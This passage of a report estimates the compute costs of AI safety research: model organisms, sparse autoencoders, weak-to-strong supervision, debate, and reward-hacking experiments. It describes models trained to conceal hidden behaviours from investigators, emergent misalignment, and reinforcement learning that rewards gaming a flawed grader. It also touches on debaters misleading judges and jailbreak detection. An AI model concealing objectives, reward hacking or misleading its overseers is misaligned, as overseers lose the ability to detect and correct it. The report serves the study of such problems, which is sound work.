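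This stage made the models much harder to investigate. Across all the tools tested, AI investigators identified the hidden behaviour in 51.3% of attempts when the model had learned it from documents and been trained only on rewritten answers. They identified it in 22.2% of attempts when the model had learned it from transcripts and then gone through KTO. A method tested only on the easier models could look more than twice as good as it would on the harder ones.

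If each concealment stage used about as much text as the transcript stage, building all 56 models would cost roughly $8,000 to $15,000 (author's estimate). That excludes pilots and the audits, which are covered in the later section on automated research. Most researchers can avoid this expense because Sheshadri and colleagues released the models and training data, along with 14B versions that can run on one H100.

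### Whether implanted traits are too shallow

The main objection to all these organisms is that a trait added in an hour of fine-tuning may be superficial, while one that arises during ordinary training could be closely tied to everything else the model has learned. Methods that detect or remove the first kind might then fail on the second. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own models, citing work by Minder and colleagues showing that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, which may make the trait easier to find.

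Emergent misalignment is easy to reverse, which supports the objection. Askin and colleagues trained misaligned models on good examples from 12 combinations of topic and task, such as summarizing financial text. Most combinations reduced misalignment nearly to zero, even when they were unrelated to the data that had caused it. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment from insecure code usually appeared late in training, after the model had largely learned the coding task. In five of the seven cases where they saw the effect, they could have avoided it by stopping training early, while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

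Some apparent cures are misleading. Rao and colleagues removed the misalignment with only about 40 good examples, and further bad examples did not bring it back. They then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid cure largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. They conclude that the phenomenon is brittle and depends on superficial features of the data. Their result also weakens one of the more striking pieces of evidence that the misalignment is shallow.

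Stopping training early may hide emergent misalignment instead of preventing it. Schreiber and Goldstein gave their early-stopped models hostile instructions, such as telling them to be evil. The 235B Qwen model gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, compared with 52–53% for the fully trained version and 21–27% for the secure-code control. But the early-stopped 671B DeepSeek model behaved more like the control, so whether early stopping hides or prevents misalignment may depend on the model.

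Drake and Eberstadt provide evidence that the trait comes partly from pretraining. They found a direction in one model's internal activity that corresponds to a misaligned character, and added it to a second model that shared only the first model's pretraining. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% when they added a random direction. Removing the direction from a model trained on openly harmful data cut its rate of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. Fine-tuning apparently strengthens a trait that was already present. However, these results come from a single model family, and some used only one seed.

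The same researchers found that the choice of fine-tuning method can change the result. On a 32B model trained on insecure code, low-rank LoRA produced 3.4% misaligned answers, but full fine-tuning on identical data produced only 0.3%. With bad medical advice, full fine-tuning did cause broad misalignment, at a rate of more than 20%. A researcher who used LoRA only to save money could mistake an effect of LoRA for a general property of the model. Checking one result with full fine-tuning would take eight H100s a few hours at most and cost less than $100 (author's estimate).

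Checking whether model organisms resemble naturally misaligned models is harder, because it requires misalignment that nobody implanted directly. Some researchers have produced broad misalignment in models that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and others alter the pretraining data. Both approaches are closer to ordinary training but need considerably more compute than a LoRA run.

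## Interpretability: the Gemma Scope sparse autoencoders

Studying a model's internals can take far more compute than changing its behavior. Fine-tuning a 9B model on a few thousand examples costs a few dollars. In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free set of sparse autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. Producing them took about three times the compute of the 7B pretraining run in the first section.

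As a language model processes a token, each layer adds its results to a list of numbers called the residual stream. In Gemma 2 9B, the list has 3,584 numbers. These are some of the model's activations, the intermediate results of its calculation. Single numbers are hard to interpret because each helps to represent many unrelated concepts. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders assume that a concept, or feature, corresponds to a pattern across the whole list. A model can then represent far more features than the list has numbers, as long as only a few are active at once.

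A sparse autoencoder searches for these patterns. Its encoder multiplies the 3,584 activations by a table of weights, which gives each feature in the dictionary a score, and sets every score below a learned threshold to zero. Its decoder multiplies each remaining score by that feature's pattern and adds up the results to rebuild the original activations. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained their autoencoders to minimise:

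loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × number of active features

A larger λ leaves fewer features active, which gives a simpler but less accurate description. Nobody knows the best balance in advance, so researchers train several autoencoders with different values of λ.

Training does not specify which concepts to find, so researchers work out what a feature means afterwards by reading the passages where it is most active. Google DeepMind's release announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), shows one feature that responds to idioms such as "knock their socks off".

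### Compute, storage and memory

The first step is to run the language model on billions of tokens and save its activations. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 billion tokens for the smallest dictionaries, 16 billion for the largest and 8 billion for the rest. A single run of Gemma 2 9B on 8 billion tokens yields activations for every layer and takes 2 × 9 billion × 8 billion = 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 100 GPU-hours.

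The next step is to shuffle the activations, because neighbouring tokens produce similar ones and training works better on a varied mixture. Anthropic described how its engineers use several passes to shuffle datasets too large for one machine's memory. If each job can hold 100 gigabytes and writes a hundred smaller files, every pass divides the size of the remaining shuffles by 100, so four passes can handle 100 petabytes.

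The researchers then train an autoencoder on the activations from one place in the model. An autoencoder with 131,072 features has two tables of weights, each 131,072 × 3,584, for a total of 940 million parameters. Training it on 8 billion tokens takes 6 × 940 million × 8 billion = 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 31 GPU-hours. Lieberum and colleagues processed a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPU chips. At that speed, the whole run would take about 24 hours (author's estimate).

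Storage is also a large problem, which these FLOP counts don't measure. At four bytes per number, activations from 8 billion tokens fill about 100 tebibytes (110 terabytes) for a single place in the 9B model. The autoencoder processes them quickly because it is so shallow, so a training job must read more than a gibibyte per second to avoid waiting for the disk. The Gemma Scope team had several jobs share each stream of data.

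Memory limits the largest dictionaries. One with about a million features has 7.5 billion parameters, nearly as many as the model whose activations it is trained on. Training it takes about 120 gigabytes of memory at 16 bytes per parameter, more than one H100 holds (author's estimate).

### The cost of Gemma Scope

Most earlier work on larger models had covered a single layer. Lieberum and colleagues trained autoencoders on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and a few more on the 27B model. The main release has more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features in total, many of which probably overlap. There are more than 2,000 autoencoders if each sparsity setting is counted separately.

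The team published two figures for the compute, which agree when converted to FLOP (author's estimates). The paper puts it at over 20% of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, and 20% of that is 6.3 × 10²². The announcement puts it at about 15% of Gemma 2 9B's training compute, excluding the compute used by a larger model that helped train it. Gemma 2 9B trained on 8 trillion tokens, which took about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and 15% of that is 6.5 × 10²².

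Adding up the training compute for the individual autoencoders gives nearly the same total. Based on the published dictionary sizes and token counts, with five sparsity settings for each dictionary, the sum is 5.9 × 10²² FLOP. Running the language models accounts for less than 2% of this, and the million-feature dictionaries account for about 30%, although they cover only six places in the models (author's estimates). The close match suggests that the published total mainly covers the released autoencoders and probably excludes pilot runs and parameter searches.

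| Work | FLOP | GPU-hours | Cost at $3.49 | Cost at $6.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run Gemma 2 9B on 8 billion tokens | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 100 | $350 | $690 |
| Fit one dictionary of 131,072 features | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ | 31 | $110 | $215 |
| Fit one dictionary of a million features | 7.2 × 10²⁰ | 500 | $1,750 | $3,450 |
| All of Gemma Scope | 6.5 × 10²² | 45,000 | $158,000 | $310,000 |

The conversions to GPU-hours and dollars are the author's estimates and use the H100 speed assumed in the first section.

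Lieberum and colleagues also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, or 22.5 million gigabytes. At an assumed cloud list price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month, storing them would cost $450,000 a month, almost three times the price of all the compute. However, they calculated that, for their own costs, storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once.

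The difference is probably that Google owns its disks. At the assumed list price, storing the activations from one place in the 9B model for ten days would cost about $730. Generating them again would cost $350 and would also produce the activations from every other place in the model. A researcher who rents everything should usually generate activations as needed, unless they expect to reuse them many times. Lieberum and colleagues agree that this is better when disk space is limited or the training settings are known in advance.

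Compression also reduces the storage needed. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), a software library for this kind of training, cut one set of activations from about 20 terabytes to 4 by storing each number in a single byte and compressing the result. Rounding the numbers to fit in a byte introduced an error of 12.5%.

Most of Gemma Scope's cost came from covering every layer, so a project that needs only one layer is far cheaper. Running the 9B model once and fitting five dictionaries of 131,072 features would cost about $900 (author's estimate).

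### Gemma Scope 2 and the problem of many layers

Google DeepMind released a larger set in December 2025, for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports more than a trillion trained parameters and about 110 petabytes of stored data, five times as much data as for the first set. At the assumed list price, the storage would cost $2.2 million a month.

The announcement gives no compute total. Training a trillion parameters on 8 billion tokens would take 4.8 × 10²² FLOP and cost about $116,000. But the trillion seems to count each dictionary once rather than once per sparsity setting. The full list of released models implies roughly four trillion parameters, which would take about 2 × 10²³ FLOP and cost $465,000. This is the author's rough estimate, and it assumes the team used as many tokens per dictionary as before.

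The new set also includes transcoders, which help researchers trace how a model arrives at an answer. An ordinary sparse autoencoder shows which features are present at one point in the calculation, but not what produced them. A transcoder predicts the output of a layer's MLP from its input, using a small number of active features. If researchers hold the attention mechanism fixed, they can calculate the direct effect of one transcoder feature on another by simple multiplication. They can then draw a graph of the features that led to a particular answer.

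These graphs can have hundreds of nodes, partly because the same concept reappears in layer after layer. A cross-layer transcoder reduces the repetition by letting a feature read from one layer and contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. This requires a much larger decoder. In a model with L layers, features from the first layer need L tables of output weights, those from the second need L − 1, and so on, for a total of L(L + 1)/2. The 26-layer Gemma 3 1B needs 351 tables instead of 26, and the 62-layer 27B model needs 1,953 instead of 62. If a chip multiplies every table in full, the compute grows with the square of the number of layers.

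Most of that work is multiplication by zero. The *Gemma Scope 2* technical paper (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes using sparse kernels, small chip programs that process only the active features. If the number of active features is fixed and each contributes to at most L layers, the compute grows roughly in proportion to L. Draye and colleagues found that this method is slower than full multiplication when too many features are active. For a dictionary 32 times as wide as its input, the break-even point was about 100 active features, so their software switches to sparse kernels during training once the number falls far enough.

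Sparse kernels do not solve the memory problem, because the chips must still hold the weights that the kernels skip. Draye and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers. The transcoder has about 20 billion parameters, far more than the model. Training used 300 million tokens and took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours, at a cost of $475. A transcoder with as many features per layer for Gemma 3 27B would have about 710 billion parameters, and training it would fill the memory of about 140 H100s (author's estimates).

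McDougall and colleagues split the decoder weights across many chips and started training from finished single-layer models, whose features were close to what the multi-layer models needed. They still describe multi-layer models as taking much more compute to train, which is probably why they released cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B models. For all five sizes, they released a substitute that takes less compute, called a crosscoder, which links features across just four layers and needs 10 tables of output weights.

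### Probes, steering and smaller dictionaries

A linear probe finds one concept, rather than the thousands that a sparse autoencoder finds. The researcher collects examples with and without the concept, records the model's activations on each, and fits one weight per activation so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used probes to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, with about 8,900 prompts for training and testing. If each prompt has 200 tokens, collecting the activations takes 3.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or 80 seconds on one H100 (author's estimate). Even at a tenth of the assumed speed, collecting them would cost less than a dollar.

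Steering uses a similar direction to change the model's behaviour. A common method is to subtract the average activations on one group of examples from those on another, then add the difference to the model's activations as it generates text. Drake and Eberstadt used the misaligned direction they moved between models, described in the previous section, in this way. Apart from collecting the examples, steering adds almost nothing to the compute needed to run the model.

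Researchers can also reuse dictionaries that others have trained. Applying one of Gemma Scope's 131,072-feature encoders adds about 5% to the compute of running Gemma 2 9B, so analysing a million tokens costs about five cents at full speed. The model and dictionary together take up about 22 gigabytes, which just fits on a high-end consumer GPU (author's estimates). Reuse limits researchers to the models, layers and training text that the original team chose. However, Smith and colleagues found that an existing dictionary trained further on a little chat data handles chat about as well as a newly trained one.

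Researchers who need their own dictionary can train a small one cheaply. In *Aligned Training* (2026), a run on 50 million tokens took about 13 minutes on one H100 and cost less than a dollar. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports much larger runs on Nvidia's older A100 chips, using 116 GPU-hours for one layer of a 1.7B model and 352 for one layer of a 1.5B model.

Evaluating sparse autoencoders can take more compute than training them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that training an autoencoder on 300 million tokens took about three H100-hours, while evaluating 16 autoencoders at many points during their training took 500–650 H100-hours. The whole project took two to three times the listed compute, or roughly $4,500 to $8,400 (author's estimate). *C²R* (2026), which proposes a way to stop autoencoders from splitting one concept into several features, used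 300 GPU-hours for all its training runs, or about $1,000 at the H100 price.

*ScopeSAE* (2026) trains one autoencoder for several layers instead of one per layer, and uses an extra backward pass through the language model to choose which layer to read. Training it on nine layers of Llama 3.2 1B, with 100 million tokens, took 7.9 hours on a single chip. Two autoencoders trained from different seeds often learn different features. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) addresses this problem with a method that takes more compute to train. The method solves a small search problem for each activation instead of scoring all the features in one pass, and this search takes about 69% of the training time.

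### Whether large dictionaries repay their cost

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), published two months before Gemma Scope, described three sparse autoencoders that Anthropic had trained on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had 34 million features. Some features responded to deception or to security holes in code, and turning a feature up could change the model's behaviour accordingly. But the team thought the model probably had orders of magnitude more features than they had found. Finding all of them, in every layer, would take much more compute than training the model. The team wrote that this "won't be tenable" and called for far more efficient algorithms.

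Compute rises so steeply because it depends on the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. Capturing rare concepts takes both a larger dictionary and more text, and doubling both quadruples the compute. Larger dictionaries also waste more of their capacity. In Anthropic's 34-million-feature dictionary, 65% of the features never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, compared with about 2% in the one-million-feature dictionary. The larger dictionary had 32 times as many features but only about 11 times as many working ones (author's estimate). Gemma Scope covered every layer with 15% of a model's training compute only because most of its dictionaries were small, and it does not claim to be complete.

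Templeton and colleagues argued that training a dictionary is worth the compute because it is trained once and yields millions of features, whereas every new probe needs its own set of examples. A dictionary can also reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. When Claude falsely claimed to have forgotten a word, the researchers noticed an active feature for internal conflict, and strengthening it made the model admit that it could not forget. In a few comparisons, they built probes from the same handful of examples they had used to find features. They could not interpret the probes, and most failed to steer the model as intended.

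Smith and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which researchers know the concept and have thousands of labelled examples. Ordinary probes detected harmful requests almost perfectly, even on new datasets and new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). No single dictionary feature could detect them adequately. A combination of about 20 features worked on familiar data but did clearly worse on the new data, and adapting the dictionary to chat closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse on activations rebuilt by the autoencoder, which suggests the autoencoder had discarded some relevant information.

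As a result, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in them, but did not call them useless. The autoencoders had quickly exposed accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, which could have misled the probes. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods matched the apparent advantages they had seen, including in spotting poor data. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they recall that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline.

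In the online discussion that followed, one reply distinguished between two kinds of negative result. Poor reconstructions and muddled features count against sparse autoencoders in particular. A method that needs little compute and does the same job as an autoencoder also weakens the case for interpretability as a whole, because fewer tasks then require looking inside the model.

Later tests have raised doubts about the dictionaries. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Most of the compute goes into reducing reconstruction error, but these results suggest that a low error is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right concepts. The interpretability company Goodfire found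 that more compute made little difference to probing results at the one place it tested in Gemma 2 2B, across a 16-fold range of dictionary sizes and an 8-fold range of training data.

Gemma Scope 2 came out nine months after the decision to lower the priority of this research, and several of the same people worked on it. McDougall and colleagues write that they are less excited about inventing new kinds of autoencoder, but interested in using existing ones to trace calculations and debug strange behaviour. This makes economic sense if one laboratory pays for the dictionaries and many outside researchers use them. A large new dictionary is harder to justify for a single question that researchers might be able to answer with a one-dollar probe.

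A small dictionary that is used repeatedly can soon save more compute than it took to train. *SAEPO* (2026) uses one to work out which parts of a model's answers deserve credit during reinforcement learning. Training the dictionary for a 1.7B model took 8.1 GPU-hours. Training runs that used it reached the usual final accuracy on their training problems in 1.35 to 1.75 hours instead of about 5.7, so the savings would offset the compute spent on the dictionary after roughly two runs (author's estimate). However, faster training does not show that the features are accurate enough to reveal a concealed objective.

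## Scalable oversight: weak-to-strong generalization and debate

Researchers in scalable oversight work with a model's answers rather than its internal activity. In the hardest case, the model outperforms its human supervisors and nobody can be sure which answers are right. Researchers therefore study a smaller gap in ability, usually between a weak model and the stronger one it supervises, on questions with known answers. Weak-to-strong experiments use nearly all their compute for fine-tuning. Most debate experiments involve no training and use their compute for reading and writing text.

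### Weak supervisors and strong students

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) trained three models for each comparison. The first, the weak supervisor, is a small model fine-tuned on correct answers to half of a dataset. It labels the other half, making some mistakes, and a larger model, the strong student, trains on those labels. The third model is another copy of the larger one, trained on correct labels. Its result is the ceiling, the score the student could reach with perfect supervision.

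The performance gap recovered (PGR) places the student between the other two:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. PGR is 0 when the student only matches its supervisor and 1 when it matches the ceiling. The measure is noisy when the supervisor and ceiling scores are close. With a supervisor at 80% and a ceiling at 84%, a one-point error in the student's score moves PGR by 0.25, so comparisons across such small gaps need several seeds.

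A student can beat its supervisor because it has already learned much of the task in pretraining, and the labels only have to draw out that ability. Burns and colleagues tested this on 22 language datasets, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR on the language tasks was about 0.25. It rose to nearly 0.8 when they changed the training loss to reward the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the labels. On chess puzzles, PGR was near zero for the smallest supervisors and above 0.4 for some narrow gaps between supervisor and student. On chatbot preferences, ordinary fine-tuning usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

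### What a weak-to-strong study costs

Suppose the supervisor has half a billion parameters, the student has seven billion, and each half of the dataset has 10,000 examples of 200 tokens. Burns and colleagues trained on their language datasets for two passes, which here means four million tokens per model. Training all three models takes 3.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. This costs about $8.50 if the chips run at a tenth of their usual speed, the cautious assumption for small runs.

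The compute needed then grows with every dataset, seed and pair of models. Some runs can be reused across pairs. A 3B model trained on correct labels can supervise a 7B student and also serve as the ceiling for a 3B student. With this reuse, the ten pairs from five model sizes need 15 training runs per dataset and seed instead of 30.

| Study | Training runs | FLOP | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
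| One pair, one dataset, one seed | 3 | 3.5 × 10¹⁷ | 2.4 | $8.50 |
| One pair, 22 datasets, three seeds | 198 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 160 | $560 |
| Ten pairs (0.5B to 14B), 22 datasets, three seeds | 990 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 1,200 | $4,200 |

These are the author's estimates for full fine-tuning at $3.49 per GPU-hour, and they exclude pilot runs. Testing a new training method on the largest design requires retraining only the students, which costs about another $3,200. Chess takes more compute, since Burns and colleagues trained each model for five passes over 50,000 puzzles. That would be about 16 times as many tokens as a language run if each puzzle takes 250 tokens.

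A researcher with less money can freeze the model and fit a linear probe to its activations. This takes one forward pass through the data, a sixth of the compute of the fine-tuning run. But in the OpenAI experiments, probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy on a subset of the language tasks, compared with 82% for fine-tuned models.

### What needed GPT-4

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size. If the model uses 300 billion parameters per token, training it on four million tokens would take 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and cost about $175, even at a tenth of the usual speed (author's estimate). Many university groups could have paid that, but they did not have the model's parameters, which they would have needed to replace its output layer with a two-way classifier, as Burns and colleagues did. They also lacked OpenAI's smaller models, which shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining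 data and together spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute.

That range changed the conclusions. PGR rose with student size on the language tasks but fell on chess. The confidence term did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning for smaller students and far better when the student was much larger than its supervisor, so a team with only small models might have discarded it. But Burns and colleagues tuned their methods on the smaller models and eight of the datasets, and held out GPT-4 for the final test. The settings carried over to GPT-4, so small models were good enough for developing the method, though not for judging how much it helped.

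Outside researchers can now work at roughly the scale of GPT-4. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) puts a 90B Llama model at around the original GPT-4's level. Its weights take up three H100s, and a LoRA run on four million tokens would cost about $35 at a tenth of the GPUs' full speed (author's estimate). But they still lack an equally wide family of matched open models, and the preference data OpenAI used remains private.

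*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a follow-up paper, combines mathematical analysis with experiments on language models and MLPs. It traces the student's limits to the quality of the supervisor and to the training objective, and warns against training the student for too long. Burns and colleagues had also seen long training hurt the student. On the language tasks, stopping each run at its best point would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding that point required the correct answers. Arb Research also lists a 2025 paper by Lang, Huang and Li that combines weak-to-strong training with debate. A later section covers Claude agents that worked on weak-to-strong supervision.

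### How a debate works

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, hoping that telling the truth would be the winning strategy when the two debaters are equally able. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested it on questions about science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens. Two copies of a model read the story and defend opposing answers. In each round, both write an argument of up to 150 words after seeing the earlier rounds but not the opponent's current argument. Software marks which of their quotations appear in the story. After three rounds, a judge who has not read the story picks an answer.

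The main comparison for debate was consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time and the judge questions it. With GPT-4-Turbo in every role, the judge was right 48% of the time without help, 54% with a consultant and 76% after a debate. A judge who could read the story scored about 92%. Selecting more persuasive arguments made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies, where a wrong but persuasive consultant has no opponent.

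The advantage depended heavily on judges not having the story that the debaters could read. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with 128 questions each. Debate beat consultancy on every task. But where judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering the question themselves. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse after reading a debate. In earlier trials by Khan and colleagues, arguments between GPT-4 debaters likewise did not help Claude 2 answer general-knowledge questions.

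Kenton and colleagues also tested letting the stronger model choose which answer to defend, as it might in real training. Judges caught its wrong choices far more often in debate than in consultancy, but they also rejected somewhat more of its right ones. Catching more wrong choices is an advantage for debate even where overall accuracy barely improves, because training will reinforce the confident mistakes that judges approve.

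### Tokens per judged question

The story accounts for most of the compute in a debate because each debater rereads it every round. If the instructions take 1,000 tokens and each turn produces a 200-token argument and 300 tokens of private notes, six turns involve reading about 50,000 tokens and writing 3,000. The judge reads another 4,000 tokens by going through the transcript twice, with the answers in swapped positions to cancel any preference for the first one.

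Khan and colleagues' strongest debaters used much more compute. For each argument, they chose the most persuasive of 16 versions, and they generated three candidates for each version because many broke the word limit. Each debate therefore required up to 288 candidate arguments, plus 96 ratings by another model.

| Debate format | Tokens read per question | Tokens written per question | Cost per question | Cost of 3,000 questions |
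|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round, one judgement | 17,000 | 1,000 | $0.06 | $170 |
| Three rounds, two judgements | 54,000 | 3,000 | $0.18 | $540 |
| Three rounds, best of 16, two judgements | 189,000 | 144,000 | $2.63 | $7,900 |

The author's estimates in the table assume prices of $2.50 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, and that the provider charges only once for a prompt that produces many candidates. On a local 70B model, the middle row would take 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 170 GPU-hours at a tenth of the GPUs' peak speed, and cost a similar amount. Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before each argument. At 3,000 per turn, the $540 study would cost about $1,300.

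The format that uses the least compute may be enough for some tasks. Kenton and colleagues found no significant loss when they cut three rounds to one, and no substantial loss when they stopped choosing the best of four arguments. Judging the answers in one random order worked as well as judging them in both orders.

A whole study still uses far more text than its main result alone requires. One debate in Kenton and colleagues' usual format takes about 31 model calls (author's estimate), but the project used about five million calls for 1,152 questions, or about 4,300 per question. The additional calls were for other protocols, several judges and repeated tests with one setting changed. If an average call read 3,000 tokens and wrote 200, the project would cost about $52,000 at the prices above (author's estimate).

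Comparing many debaters further multiplies the compute needed. Khan and colleagues ranked 20 debaters by pairing those of similar strength, which took 40 matches instead of the 190 in a full round-robin. Each match still covered 291 questions, and the debaters argued each question twice, swapping sides, which made 23,280 debates in total. The team skipped a planned fifth round to save money.

### Training the debaters

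These studies mostly prompted existing models to argue. The theoretical case for debate concerns debaters trained with the judge's verdict as their reward, so prompting tests it only indirectly. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters this way in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, by having a model debate against itself. Judges became more accurate on a long reading task as the debaters got better at winning. Training consultants to persuade did not improve judge accuracy.

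Training a model to imitate human debaters is the cheap way to teach it to debate. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo with four passes over 1,063 winning arguments, shortening the stories to fit the context window, and it became a somewhat better debater. At 4,000 tokens per example, the same training on an 8B model would cost about $20 with the hardware running at a tenth of its peak speed (author's estimate).

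Self-play costs more because the model has to produce its own training data and nobody knows in advance how many debates it will need. Training an 8B model for 200 updates, each based on 256 three-round debates, would take 51,200 debates, 17 times as many as in the 3,000-question study. Each debate would take about five times the compute, since reinforcement learning uses ten FLOP per parameter per token where prompting uses two, and the story's tokens count in every pass. One training run would take about 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP and cost $5,400, including a 70B judge. Prompting the same 8B model through 3,000 debates would cost about $66. Three seeds, with trained consultants for comparison, would bring the total to roughly $32,000 before any tuning (author's estimates).

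### Paying human judges

Khan and colleagues also paid human judges $35 an hour. They recruited 30 people, kept 21 after training and a trial period, and collected 6,476 judgements in more than 1,000 hours. Wages came to at least $35,000, or about $5.40 per nine-minute judgement. Only 953 of the judgements were for the final test, so each of those cost about $37, including wages for training and earlier experiments (author's estimates). These figures exclude platform fees and the researchers' time.

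One human verdict costs $5.40, so judging each of 3,000 debates once would cost $16,000, thirty times the price of generating the debates. Pooling the votes of six people raised accuracy from 88% to as much as 98%, but six votes per debate would cost $97,000. Having people provide the rewards for the self-play run above would cost about $276,000 in wages, so training experiments rely on model judges.

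Experiments with human judges have limits that more money does not remove. A person who has seen one debate about a story already knows part of the plot, while a model can judge the same question repeatedly with no memory of it. After excluding such overlaps and unsuitable questions, the team had only 200 questions for human judges.

People judged debates correctly 88% of the time, compared with 76% for GPT-4-Turbo, though newer models may have narrowed that gap. The researchers found that in two-thirds of the debates people misjudged, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. Better debaters might therefore help more than additional judges. Human studies can be much simpler. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable assistant while answering hard questions did substantially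 better than either the assistant alone or unaided people.

### Whether small models can stand in for people

The argument for using small models is that the experiments need only a pair of models with a gap in ability. Burns and colleagues point out that researchers can then study how results change with model size without expensive models, and get results quickly without recruiting people. A $560 study can show that a method fails under easy conditions, or that a student sometimes avoids its supervisor's mistakes. It is much weaker evidence of how large an effect would be with a wider gap, as the confidence term and the chess results showed.

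Models can also be too small to be informative. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) treats oversight as a contest and gives each side an Elo rating, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven. Across four games, including debate and one about backdoors in code, a model's rating rises with its general ability, but only between two plateaus. Below the lower one the model cannot play the game, and above the upper one extra ability stops helping. A judge on the lower plateau would make any protocol look useless, which may be what happened to Gemma 7B. Engels also calculates when oversight is likely to succeed through a chain of supervisors, in which each oversees a slightly stronger model that then becomes the next supervisor. The calculations extrapolate the fitted trends, so an error in the extrapolation would carry through the whole chain.

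Widening the gap between models would still leave two differences that Burns and colleagues consider important. First, a model trained on human writing is likely to be good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes, and might learn to tell supervisors what they expect to hear. GPT-4 had no comparable practice at imitating small models, and larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. Second, the strong models had probably seen much of the test material in pretraining, written by competent people. Knowledge that no human has written down could be harder to draw out. An experiment with image models partly addressed this second concern, because its student outperformed a weak supervisor without having seen any labels in pretraining.

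Debate studies have a related weakness. Developers had trained the debaters to be honest, and those assigned a false answer sometimes conceded, which made the judge's job easier. A model trying to mislead its judge might argue better. The questions also usually have only two possible answers, whereas supervising an AI agent means judging a long series of actions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a protocol with formal guarantees for supervising agents as they work.

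One of these gaps would be fairly cheap to narrow. Burns and colleagues suggest checking whether results hold when people with limited knowledge, such as eight-year-olds, supervise a strong model. Adults who know little about the subject would be easier to hire. At a minute per label and $35 an hour, 10,000 labels would cost about $5,800, compared with $35 for the LoRA run that uses them (author's estimate). The student would then learn from human mistakes, and researchers could still score it against the correct answers.

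## Reinforcement learning: experiments on reward hacking

Fine-tuned model organisms learn bad behaviour from examples that researchers supply. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own examples, and a flaw in the grading can lead it to reward hack. Experiments on reward hacking come closer to showing how misalignment could arise by accident, but a run can take tens or hundreds of times as much compute as fine-tuning a model of the same size.

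### The cost of a training step

Each training step starts with a batch of prompts, such as programming problems. The model writes several attempts at each one, called rollouts, and a program grades them, often by running tests. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, the software compares each rollout's score with the average for the same prompt. If two of 16 rollouts pass and score 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.125, so the passes are 0.875 above average and the failures 0.125 below it. The update makes the passing text more likely and the failing text slightly less likely. The next step needs fresh rollouts from the updated model.

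The compute is roughly:

10 × parameters × prompts per step × rollouts per prompt × tokens per rollout × steps

The figure of ten FLOP comes from the first section. It includes two FLOP for the reference copy, which lets the software penalise the model for drifting too far from its starting point. Without that penalty, the count falls to eight.

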